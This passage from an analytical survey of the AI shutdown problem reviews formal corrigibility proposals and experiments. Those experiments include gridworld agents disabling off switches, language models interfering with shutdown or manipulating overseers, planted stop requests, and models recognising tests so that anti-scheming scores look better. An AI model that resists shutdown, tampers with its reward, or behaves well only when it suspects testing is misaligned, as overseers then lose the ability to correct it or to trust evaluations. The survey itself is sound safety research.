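- Another, REWIRE, permanently replaces every reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
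- In some states that people consider catastrophic, the reward function still pays a positive amount.

The agent never chooses OFF when continuing is worth more than 0, and it chooses REWIRE whenever it can. If the largest genuine reward is 1, the constant is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, then the agent earns at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total from honest work and 30 from tampering. Nayebi also constructs a case in which the agent goes through a catastrophe to reach a large reward beyond it.

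The result is limited to cases where the reward function is already wrong about catastrophes and the environment offers an enormous incentive to tamper. In the part about OFF, nobody asks the agent to shut down, so its "resistance" consists of not switching itself off unprompted.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi's alternative is an assistant that scores each exchange on five objectives, in descending order of importance:

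| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 for no impact, otherwise down to −1, using a form of attainable utility preservation |
| Usefulness | The value of the task, between −B and B |

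The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights far enough apart that the lower objectives can never outweigh deference. In an example that is not from the paper, let B be 10, let the smallest possible impact penalty be 0.1, and let the weights be 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1. The assistant scores 313 − 202 − 201 − 10 = −100 if it waits but also lies, has the maximum impact and does the task as badly as possible. The best score it could get by acting without approval is −313 + 202 + 10 = −101, so it always waits.

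This holds whatever the assistant believes, so greater confidence does not make it less likely to defer, unlike in the off-switch game. The assistant also waits for people who make mistakes. In the earlier example of the user who wants to delete files, it would give up the plan worth 7/4 and get 1, or 2 if it could tell the user which code it had.

The design avoids the impossibility proof because its score now includes terms for waiting and honesty, and because Nayebi's exchange contains no REWIRE action. Splitting the reward into five parts isn't the reason, since the weighted sum is still a single number. By the arithmetic of Nayebi's proof, this assistant would also have an incentive to replace its score with a constant more than twice the score's maximum if it had the chance. He says that in practice designers would hard-wire the objectives and make sure that every subagent inherits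 them unchanged. That may be sensible engineering, but the theorem assumes these safeguards rather than proving that they hold.

### What the guarantee needs

A real assistant would have to learn its objectives, and Nayebi's bound on the chance of misconduct depends on how accurately it learns them. With the weights above and perfect planning, the bound stays under 1 per cent in a single exchange only if the learned score is within about 0.0002 of the true one, on a scale that runs into the hundreds. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

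The learned score must be this accurate in *every* possible exchange. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is a much weaker requirement. If the learned score is off by 100 in one exchange in a million and exact in all the others, the mean-squared error is only 0.01, but the theorem depends on the largest error, which is 100.

Over many rounds, an assistant might misbehave now to score more later. The proof rules this out only if the assistant cares very little about future rewards. Nayebi puts the limit on the discount factor at one third in the most favourable case, which makes a reward three rounds away worth 1/27 of its value. His inequalities imply a limit below one ninth, because the three weights above the low-impact one must be larger still, and they add to what the assistant could gain later. For more patient agents he suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping them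 all in proportion shrinks both sides of the inequality equally, so the limit stays the same.

The guarantee of net benefit is even weaker in the version with many rounds. The bound is useful only if the task's expected value is at least B in the worst situation without misconduct. Since B is also the task's maximum value, the task must be worth exactly B in expectation in every such situation, and even then the permitted error is zero. This is because the proof allows shutdown itself to be worth as much as B. If shutdown were worth 0, the same reasoning would permit some error.

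Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite the assistant's objectives. He proves that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever misbehave. Such a program could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. He proposes simulating agents repeatedly over a limited number of steps instead. His definition of safety for this test requires a zero chance of misconduct, but the test passes any agent whose estimated chance is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of simulations would usually pass.

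### Rewriting the shutdown problem

Nayebi tries to meet all five desiderata. Thornley aims for roughly the same ones except the fourth, which concerns obedient subagents. POST does not address subagents, which is a failure by the standard of Soares and colleagues but not by Thornley's.

Thorstad changes the task further. He asks for an agent that

1. shuts down in circumstances C when someone requests it,
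2. doesn't try to prevent such requests in circumstances C, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The list leaves out the ban on causing a shutdown. It refers to requests because a button is only one way to tell a system to stop. His paper is about arguments for existential risk, so he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

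Several of the earlier counterexamples don't count as failures under Thorstad's conditions, even though the agents are the same. A utility-indifferent agent that arranges a button press after an unlucky coin toss breaks desideratum 3, but Thorstad has no such requirement. An agent that ignores a request to stop a harmless task breaks desideratum 1 but not Thorstad's first condition, because no catastrophe is at stake. Utility indifference still failed at the purpose its designers gave it, but that failure doesn't show that the agent would be dangerous in the circumstances that concern Thorstad.

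His version suits his question of whether people could stop an AI system before it caused a catastrophe, but it is incomplete as a specification for engineers. People often want to stop a system because they can't tell whether it is about to do something terrible. An agent that obeys only in catastrophic circumstances would need to recognise them, and it might be wrong in exactly the cases that worry its operators. The practical answer is to have the agent obey in ordinary circumstances too, which brings back most of the original problem.

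### Agents that want to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further than dropping the ban and defend building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has no final goal that is better served by staying on. It could also act as a tripwire, because if it became capable enough to escape its developers' control, it would use that ability to turn itself off.

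*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* discusses a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues in which shutdown has a reward of 0 and every other state has a negative reward. The agent switches itself off at the first opportunity, so it is fairly safe but never gets anything done.

The designers could keep the button out of the agent's reach and press it once the agent had finished a job. The agent might then do harm in order to be switched off, as Soares and colleagues feared. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 unit to the agent, with a discount factor of 0.9 for each hour it has to wait. A job that takes 20 hours is then worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If starting a fire would make people press the button within two hours, the fire is worth at least 0.81. If the agent could press the button itself, it would have no reason to start a fire, but it would also have no reason to do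 the job.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the danger that such agents will manipulate people into shutting them down. In the example, the proposal would have to make honest work the quickest and surest way to get switched off. That might be feasible for a weak agent in a closed environment, but a more capable agent has more ways to alarm people. Safety then depends on how well the designers have blocked the other ways to get shut down. POST was supposed to make this unnecessary by removing the preference for an early shutdown.

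Thorstad drops the ban to allow for an agent that encourages people to stop it because its own actions would be catastrophic. Such a warning helps people decide well. His reason doesn't extend to the fire, which gives people a new reason to press the button and does damage that remains after the agent has shut down. His first two conditions permit both the warning and the fire, as long as no existential catastrophe is involved, while the five desiderata rule out any incentive to cause a press, even by an honest warning.

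Carey and Everitt's caution condition, that shutting the agent down does no harm on average, comes closer to separating the two cases. A truthful warning can satisfy it, while an agent that burns down a building to get itself switched off fails unless it has also done enough lasting good to compensate. Applying the condition still requires someone to judge how much harm the fire did.

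## Measured criteria in trained agents and language models

The proofs so far concern idealised agents that follow an exact rule, usually to maximise expected utility. A trained system does not follow such a rule exactly, and its developers can usually only test it. They define a score, such as the share of shutdown requests the system obeys, and use it as the formal criterion.

Tests on trained systems can show whether training produces the behaviour that a theory assumes, and they can reveal what a score doesn't measure. They can't refute the theorems. For example, a utility-indifferent maximiser has a reason to build the button-pressing arm whether or not any existing system would build one.

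### An off switch in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small environments for eight safety problems. The agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, a method called reinforcement learning. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually want.

In the off-switch environment, the agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, which represents somebody switching it off. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the switch.

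Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to disable the switch, but Rainbow did not. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions, so it learns that pressing the button to disable the switch increases its reward. Rainbow values each square by the best move available from it, even if an interruption stops the agent from making that move. Orseau and Armstrong had predicted this difference in 2016. The difference appeared only after a small change to Rainbow, which made it learn from the move the interruption imposed instead of the move it had chosen.

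The performance score barely differs between the two agents. It counts reward only in episodes without an interruption, so an agent that disables its switch loses only about 4 points, all for the detour. Leike and colleagues call the score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, and warn that it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Training an agent on the score could also introduce a bias. Utility indifference has a similar weakness, which the agent with the mechanical arm exploits.

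In another of their environments, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A tester who looked only at the supervised episodes would have missed this.

### Fewer side effects in SafeLife

Impact penalties have also worked in larger environments than the gridworlds described earlier. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid come alive or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

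The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which nobody picked by hand. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number during 100,000 steps of random exploration, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. Turner and his co-authors compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
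| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Each result is an average over several sets of eight environments, though the agents were tested in the same environments they were trained in. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight, as expected from the theory. The agent became more cautious as the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

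Results can depend heavily on the side-effect score. A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from that cell's starting state, protected green cells better than attainable utility did in two of the four tasks. In the three tasks without random new cells, almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so this penalty closely tracks the side-effect score. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

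The score measures only damage to green cells, and an agent could gain power through a subagent without disturbing any of them. SafeLife therefore supports the claim that the penalty reduces breakage, but it doesn't test the part of the penalty that a subagent undermines.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley's proposal requires an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) treat an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This gives them a behavior they can train and measure.

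Their agents collect coins in a gridworld that has a button for delaying shutdown. Each agent plays the same gridworld 64 times in a row and can't tell the attempts apart. On attempt number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in all four earlier attempts. On the fifth attempt, the formula multiplies the reward for another long run by 0.9² = 0.81 and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent would do best to alternate, but it doesn't know which attempt it is on. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

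The paper measures success with two scores. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. USEFULNESS is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The paper capitalizes both names so that readers won't confuse the scores with neutrality and usefulness in the ordinary sense.

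Ten agents trained this way averaged 0.99 on NEUTRALITY and 0.90 on USEFULNESS, while ten agents trained only to collect coins averaged 0.20 and 0.94. But half the time, an agent with a perfect NEUTRALITY score presses the button that delays its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent will seldom choose between runs of definite length, because its actions will only shift the odds of each length. They argue that an agent with no preference about length won't give anything up to shift those odds. An agent that did would resemble someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about how training will generalise, which only an experiment can check.

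Cullen and colleagues ran such an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They trained it on 400 written versions of the coin task and tested it on 1,000 new ones, where it scored 0.966 on NEUTRALITY and the maximum on USEFULNESS. They then gave it 100 prompts in which it could weaken oversight by influencing a human overseer. The model trained without the new reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and the model trained with it did so 47 per cent of the time. The fall is large, but a model that had only learned to pick at random would also have ended up near 50 per cent.

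The USEFULNESS score is also easy to misread. The trained model took the short run, with its smaller coin, in 564 of the 1,000 tests and still scored the maximum, because the score doesn't count coins available only in a longer run. Thorstad called the loss of those coins a safety tax.

A version of the study from June 2026 separates random choice from neutrality more carefully. Cullen and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about a variety of tasks. They then tested the models on 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown makes the work worse. In one of them, a model is drafting a mayor's speech:

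| | Leave the odds alone | Influence shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

As in Thornley's own example, a model that maximised its expected score would influence shutdown and a neutral one would not. Here are the results before and after training:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
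|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUTRALITY | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown is the likelier answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Both models meet the trained criterion almost perfectly but still give substantial probability to an option that a neutral agent would always reject. Qwen influences shutdown on fewer than 1 prompt in 100 if the software always takes the likelier answer, but on about 30 in 100 if the software samples answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do.

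Random choice alone can't explain these results, since both models' rates fell well below 50 per cent. Qwen also behaved roughly as the theory predicts on three sets of control prompts. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its work at either length, was nearly indifferent when its work was unaffected, and tended to avoid it when its work suffered. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when that would have improved its work, so its lower rate may partly come from a general bias against such options.

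None of this contradicts Thornley's theorem. The models come close to satisfying POST on the test prompts, but nobody has shown that they satisfy the theorem's other conditions.

### Language models that keep working

Commercial language models are not trained to meet any of these criteria, so researchers have tested whether they stop when told to. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. A run counted as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Across more than 100,000 runs, several models sometimes resisted. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some did so in up to 97 per cent of runs.

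The result started a dispute about why the models resisted shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that an early version of the test gave models conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models which instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and his co-authors also found that clearer and stronger instructions changed the results, which would be odd if the models had a fixed drive to survive. But ambiguity doesn't explain well why a model would interfere with the shutdown after being told not to.

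Models might also ignore a shutdown request because they doubt that it comes from anyone with authority. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested this by giving models a way to check. They cut off recorded software-engineering sessions partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded the response. The request could be a plain "Stop now, please", or it could cite an emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could first ask to have the request's digital signature checked. It counted as complying if it chose to stop, with or without the check, and as failing to comply if it postponed the shutdown, refused, or kept issuing commands for its task.

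Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using 50 sessions from each of three datasets. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, two collections of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, which consists of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which the request was planted in a file that the model read, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

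| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Obeyed planted requests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The middle column alone makes Gemini look far safer than Fable 5, but Gemini also stopped for most of the planted requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of the planted requests and complied every time once it could check who was asking, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about unsigned messages.

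Uncertainty about authority doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine, compared with 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Multiplying these shares by the overall non-compliance rates shows that models ignored a confirmed request in fewer than 1 per cent of all tests in each dataset.

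The reasons models gave for not complying don't point to a single cause. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, though few of those models had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 26 per cent put the task first. Kimi treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Another 18.5 per cent on SWE-chat agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so they counted as non-compliant. Biyani and colleagues caution that another AI model assigned these labels, and that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

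An agent that maximised the value of finished work would gain most from continuing when it was nearly done. DeepSeek fits this pattern on SWE-bench, where its rate rose from 1.6 per cent early in the session to 6.1 per cent at the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because the model became less suspicious of the requests. A single incentive to keep running doesn't explain both results. The low overall rates also don't show that the incentive in the theorems is harmless, since a model that doesn't consistently maximise anything may never act on it.

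Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant, which is the largest gap between this score and the intended property. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the tests measure obedience but not vigilance. The tests also blocked the models' task commands and recorded only how each model responded to a single request, so they don't show that an agent would stay stopped.

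### When a model recognises the test

A model might also comply because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Ordinary SWE-chat transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than real work to these judges, though the models under test may have judged differently.

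Recognition matters most when developers use a low test score as evidence that their training has worked. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tests a way to reduce *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers couldn't measure scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to consult written principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training.

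The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for the model o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness lowers the rate of covert actions and that its absence raises the rate, so they could not rule out that awareness caused part of the fall.

They don't estimate how much of the fall came from the model recognising tests, but simple arithmetic shows how much could have. Suppose the original o3 never recognised a test, and the trained o3 behaves perfectly whenever it does. If the trained model recognised half of the tests, its rate of covert actions in the other half would be 0.8 per cent, far below the original model's 13 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent of them, its rate in the rest would be 4 per cent. Recognition could account for the whole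 fall only if the model recognised about 97 per cent of the tests. In that case, the score would accurately record how the model behaved in the tests, but its rate of covert actions in real use could still be 13 per cent.

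## Whether these failures are cases of Goodhart's law

A test score that improves because a model has learned to recognise tests looks like a case of Goodhart's law, as do several of the earlier failures. Whether the law applies affects the remedy. Optimising less may be enough if optimisation made a good measure unreliable, but a measure that never covered the danger has to be replaced with a better one.

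### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term *Goodhart effect* for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so it allows only states where M exceeds some threshold. They describe four variants, which often occur together.

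*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from random error alone. Suppose M = G + noise, where the goal G and the noise are independent and each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. States that score 4 on M then have an average G of 2, because selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, describes this as the easiest variant to beat. Bayes' rule gives the right discount to apply to the score, here one half. A higher M still means a higher G on average, so choosing the highest score remains sensible.

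*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a range where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings predict wind damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane.

In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes what the measure depends on. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters pupils' test scores makes the scores useless as a measure of learning.

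*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post on an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" seems remote from Goodhart's original law. Both problems come up in shutdown research. Nearly every failure there involves a capable agent and so could count as adversarial, and random noise explains very few.

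Some cases fit Goodhart's law well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an agent that responds to a reward pursues its original goal plus the regulator's metric. An agent with an impact penalty has a goal of the same form. Like the cobra breeders, the agent that puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt produces what the designers reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

When an agent builds a subagent to evade a penalty on its own power, that is a case of causal Goodhart. The penalty's measure of power works as long as the agent's power lies in its own abilities, and the agent changes that by giving the power to the subagent.

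Test recognition may be a case of extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary models, a lower rate of covert actions in tests probably indicates a safer model. But training that pushes the rate almost to zero may produce a model that recognises tests, and its low rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside them.

### The agent's search and the researcher's search

Goodhart's law could apply to an agent's search for the action with the highest utility or to a researcher's search for a design that satisfies a formal criterion. The agent with the vase is trying to lower its penalty. A utility-indifferent agent satisfies Soares and colleagues' theorem because of how they built its utility function, not because it is trying to.

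Searching for a design that meets a criterion doesn't necessarily make the criterion less reliable. Suppose 5 in 100 candidate designs meet a criterion, and only 1 of those 5 also has the intended property. A researcher who tries designs at random until one passes has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with a design that has the property, however many attempts it takes, because the criterion was already that unreliable before the search began.

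This changes when the search adapts to the criterion. Training does this automatically, by repeatedly adjusting a model in whatever way improves its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the risk for systems trained against a reward model, a network that scores a system's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, in which case training produces longer answers that are no better.

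In that example, training exploits the measure without any scheming by the model. The paper reserves "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, which the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough to do. It warns that the trends it found may no longer hold once models can. Training would then favour whatever raises the score while the model also looked for further ways to raise it.

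### Exploited measures, omissions and lapsed assumptions

Offsetting is a clear case of an agent exploiting a measure. Returning the vase to the belt stops the penalty, so the agent gains by doing what the designers didn't want.

Other failures come from an *omission*, where the criterion leaves out part of the concern. The indifference theorem of Soares and colleagues doesn't require the agent to keep its machines responsive to the shutdown button, so the agent writes software that ignores the button because it needs fewer resources, not because the agent gains from the machines' failure to stop.

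In the off-switch game, an assumption of the proof stops holding. The robot prefers to wait because it is uncertain, and it loses that preference once it is confident enough. This happens without anyone optimising a measure of deference.

An agent can also exploit an omission. The theorem about indifference doesn't account for the agent causing a button press, and the agent gains by arranging one after an unlucky coin toss. Penalties on an agent's own power omit the power of its subagents. In these cases, Goodhart's law describes how the agent uses the gap, but the gap was in the designers' criterion before the agent began to optimise.

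One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the failure would go away if the agent were worse at searching for plans:

| Failure | Fault | Would a weaker search help? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the vase back | Exploited measure | Yes, if the agent misses the plan |
| Building a subagent | Omission, then exploitation | Yes, if the agent misses the plan |
| Causing a press after bad luck | Omission, then exploitation | Yes, if the agent misses the plan |
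| Writing software that ignores the button | Omission | No |
| Bypassing the off switch out of confidence | Lapsed assumption | No |

An agent doesn't need to be clever to prefer software worth 100 units to software worth 99. If it accepted any software worth at least 95, it might pick the careful software, but it would have no reason to prefer it. The confident robot compares only three options, so a weaker search wouldn't change its choice either.

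Regressional Goodhart can make the robot's overconfidence worse. A robot that picks the action with the highest estimated value from a long list will tend to pick one it has overrated. Bayes' rule corrects for this if the robot has a sound model of its own errors, but a robot that misreads people doesn't have one.

### The case for optimising less

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They start from two gaps between what developers intend and what they get. The training objective never captures the intention exactly, and training never fully achieves the objective because data, computing power and model size are limited.

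They then draw on mathematical work about how strong optimisation affects such gaps. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the equation M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true value and ξ is the measure's error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, in a sense the paper defines precisely, then a higher M goes with a *lower* G among the top scores, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law.

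A simplified example, which is not from either paper, shows why rare large errors are so harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. The measure is exact for 999 of them and 20 points too high for one, picked at random. A plan drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores has an average true value of about 9.5. Selecting harder, by taking only the highest-scoring plan, always yields the overrated one, whose true value averages 5, the same as a plan chosen at random from all 1,000.

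Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, because they can't measure G directly. Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early or limiting the capacity of models. They expect that further optimisation will otherwise produce systems that resist correction.

The mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues call the strong version only a "plausible default". Their argument also makes a limit on optimisation hard to set, because a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a proposed limit lies below it. A limit also wouldn't fix an omission in the criterion, since even a mildly optimised agent may choose software that ignores the button.

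In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth reaches a related conclusion without relying on probability distributions. He argues that, under plausible conditions, maximising any fixed proxy eventually makes things worse by the standard of what people actually value. He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which several features of the world matter and all of them use limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of them. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise someone could raise the proxy further by taking resources from that feature.

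In his example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both start at 3, the true value is 6. Maximising happiness alone leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, which lowers the true value to 4.25. If both start at 2, the true value starts at 4, so the same endpoint is a small improvement.

Neth therefore needs a condition under which the endpoint is worse than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed one, *Compactness*. He objects that it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces it with *Actual Balance*, which holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

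Neth's model covers the software that ignores the button. Keeping the machines stoppable uses resources, and the indifferent agent's corrected utility function assigns no value to doing so. Actual Balance also allows things to get worse from the first step. A plain omission can therefore count as what he calls *proxy failure*, but it isn't a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense unless optimisation destroys a relationship that held before.

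Neth considers several remedies, including "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop when they notice things getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. With an AI system, stopping means switching it off. He acknowledges that the system might not allow this, and that people may not notice the decline in time or may misjudge its cause. He argues that ensuring an AI system will let people switch it off is still more tractable than finding an optimal proxy for every situation. That may be true, but shutdown research also relies on proxies for safe behaviour, so researchers can't assume the off switch will work.

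### Definitions that survive optimisation

The other remedy is a better definition. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people can avoid Goodhart's law by finding what he calls *true names*, mathematical formulations of a concept that keep working however hard someone optimises for them. In his view, robust alignment strategies typically need true names for ideas such as goals, optimisation, human values or corrigibility.

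He illustrates the problem with a story about a Soviet factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, it produced tiny, useless ones. When they switched to total weight, it produced heavy lumps of steel.

Wentworth's example of a successful definition concerns electronic equipment that leaks radio signals. The designers first make sure that the leaked signal has zero *correlation* with the signals inside. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between two quantities, so an attacker may still find a relationship of another shape. He instead proposes zero *mutual information*, which rules out any statistical relationship.

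Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equipment leaks its square, Y = X²:

| X | Y | X × Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The averages of X and of X × Y are both 0, so X and Y are uncorrelated. But an attacker who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 can narrow X to two values. The attacker's chance of guessing X rises from 1/3 to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

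Mutual information picks up the leak. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The two rows with Y = 1 contribute 2 × 1/3 × log₂(3/2) = 0.390, and the row with Y = 0 contributes 1/3 × log₂(3) = 0.528. The total is 0.918 bits, out of the 1.585 bits needed to identify X. If the mutual information were zero, Y would have the same probabilities whatever X was, so the attacker's chance of guessing X would stay at 1/3, regardless of their skill or computing power.

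### Objections to true names

One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. If two people each toss a fair coin three times, both may get heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from these tosses is again 0.918 bits, although the coins are independent. The commenter added that two physical signals are never perfectly independent.

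Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is wrong by at most 1 unit in every situation. The plan with the highest proxy score is at most 2 units worse than the best plan, because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most 1 and underrate the best plan by at most 1. So a proxy leads to disaster only if it is badly wrong somewhere. The commenter answered that limited data can't establish such a bound either. Another participant pointed out that engineers do bound some errors, for example by building a thick enough lead wall around a transmitter.

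The bound is correct, but it has to hold in every situation the agent might bring about. Nayebi's guarantee for learned objectives depends on the same kind of accuracy. The indifferent agent's preference for software that ignores the button shows how far a measure can fall short of this standard.

A further objection is that the designers may apply a perfect definition to the wrong quantities. Suppose a device holds a secret bit and leaks a random bit by radio. Its power consumption is high if the two bits differ and low if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the power consumption alone reveals anything about the secret, but somebody who observes both can determine it exactly. Zero mutual information between the radio signal and the secret correctly defines "the radio signal alone reveals nothing", but the designers wanted the attacker to learn nothing.

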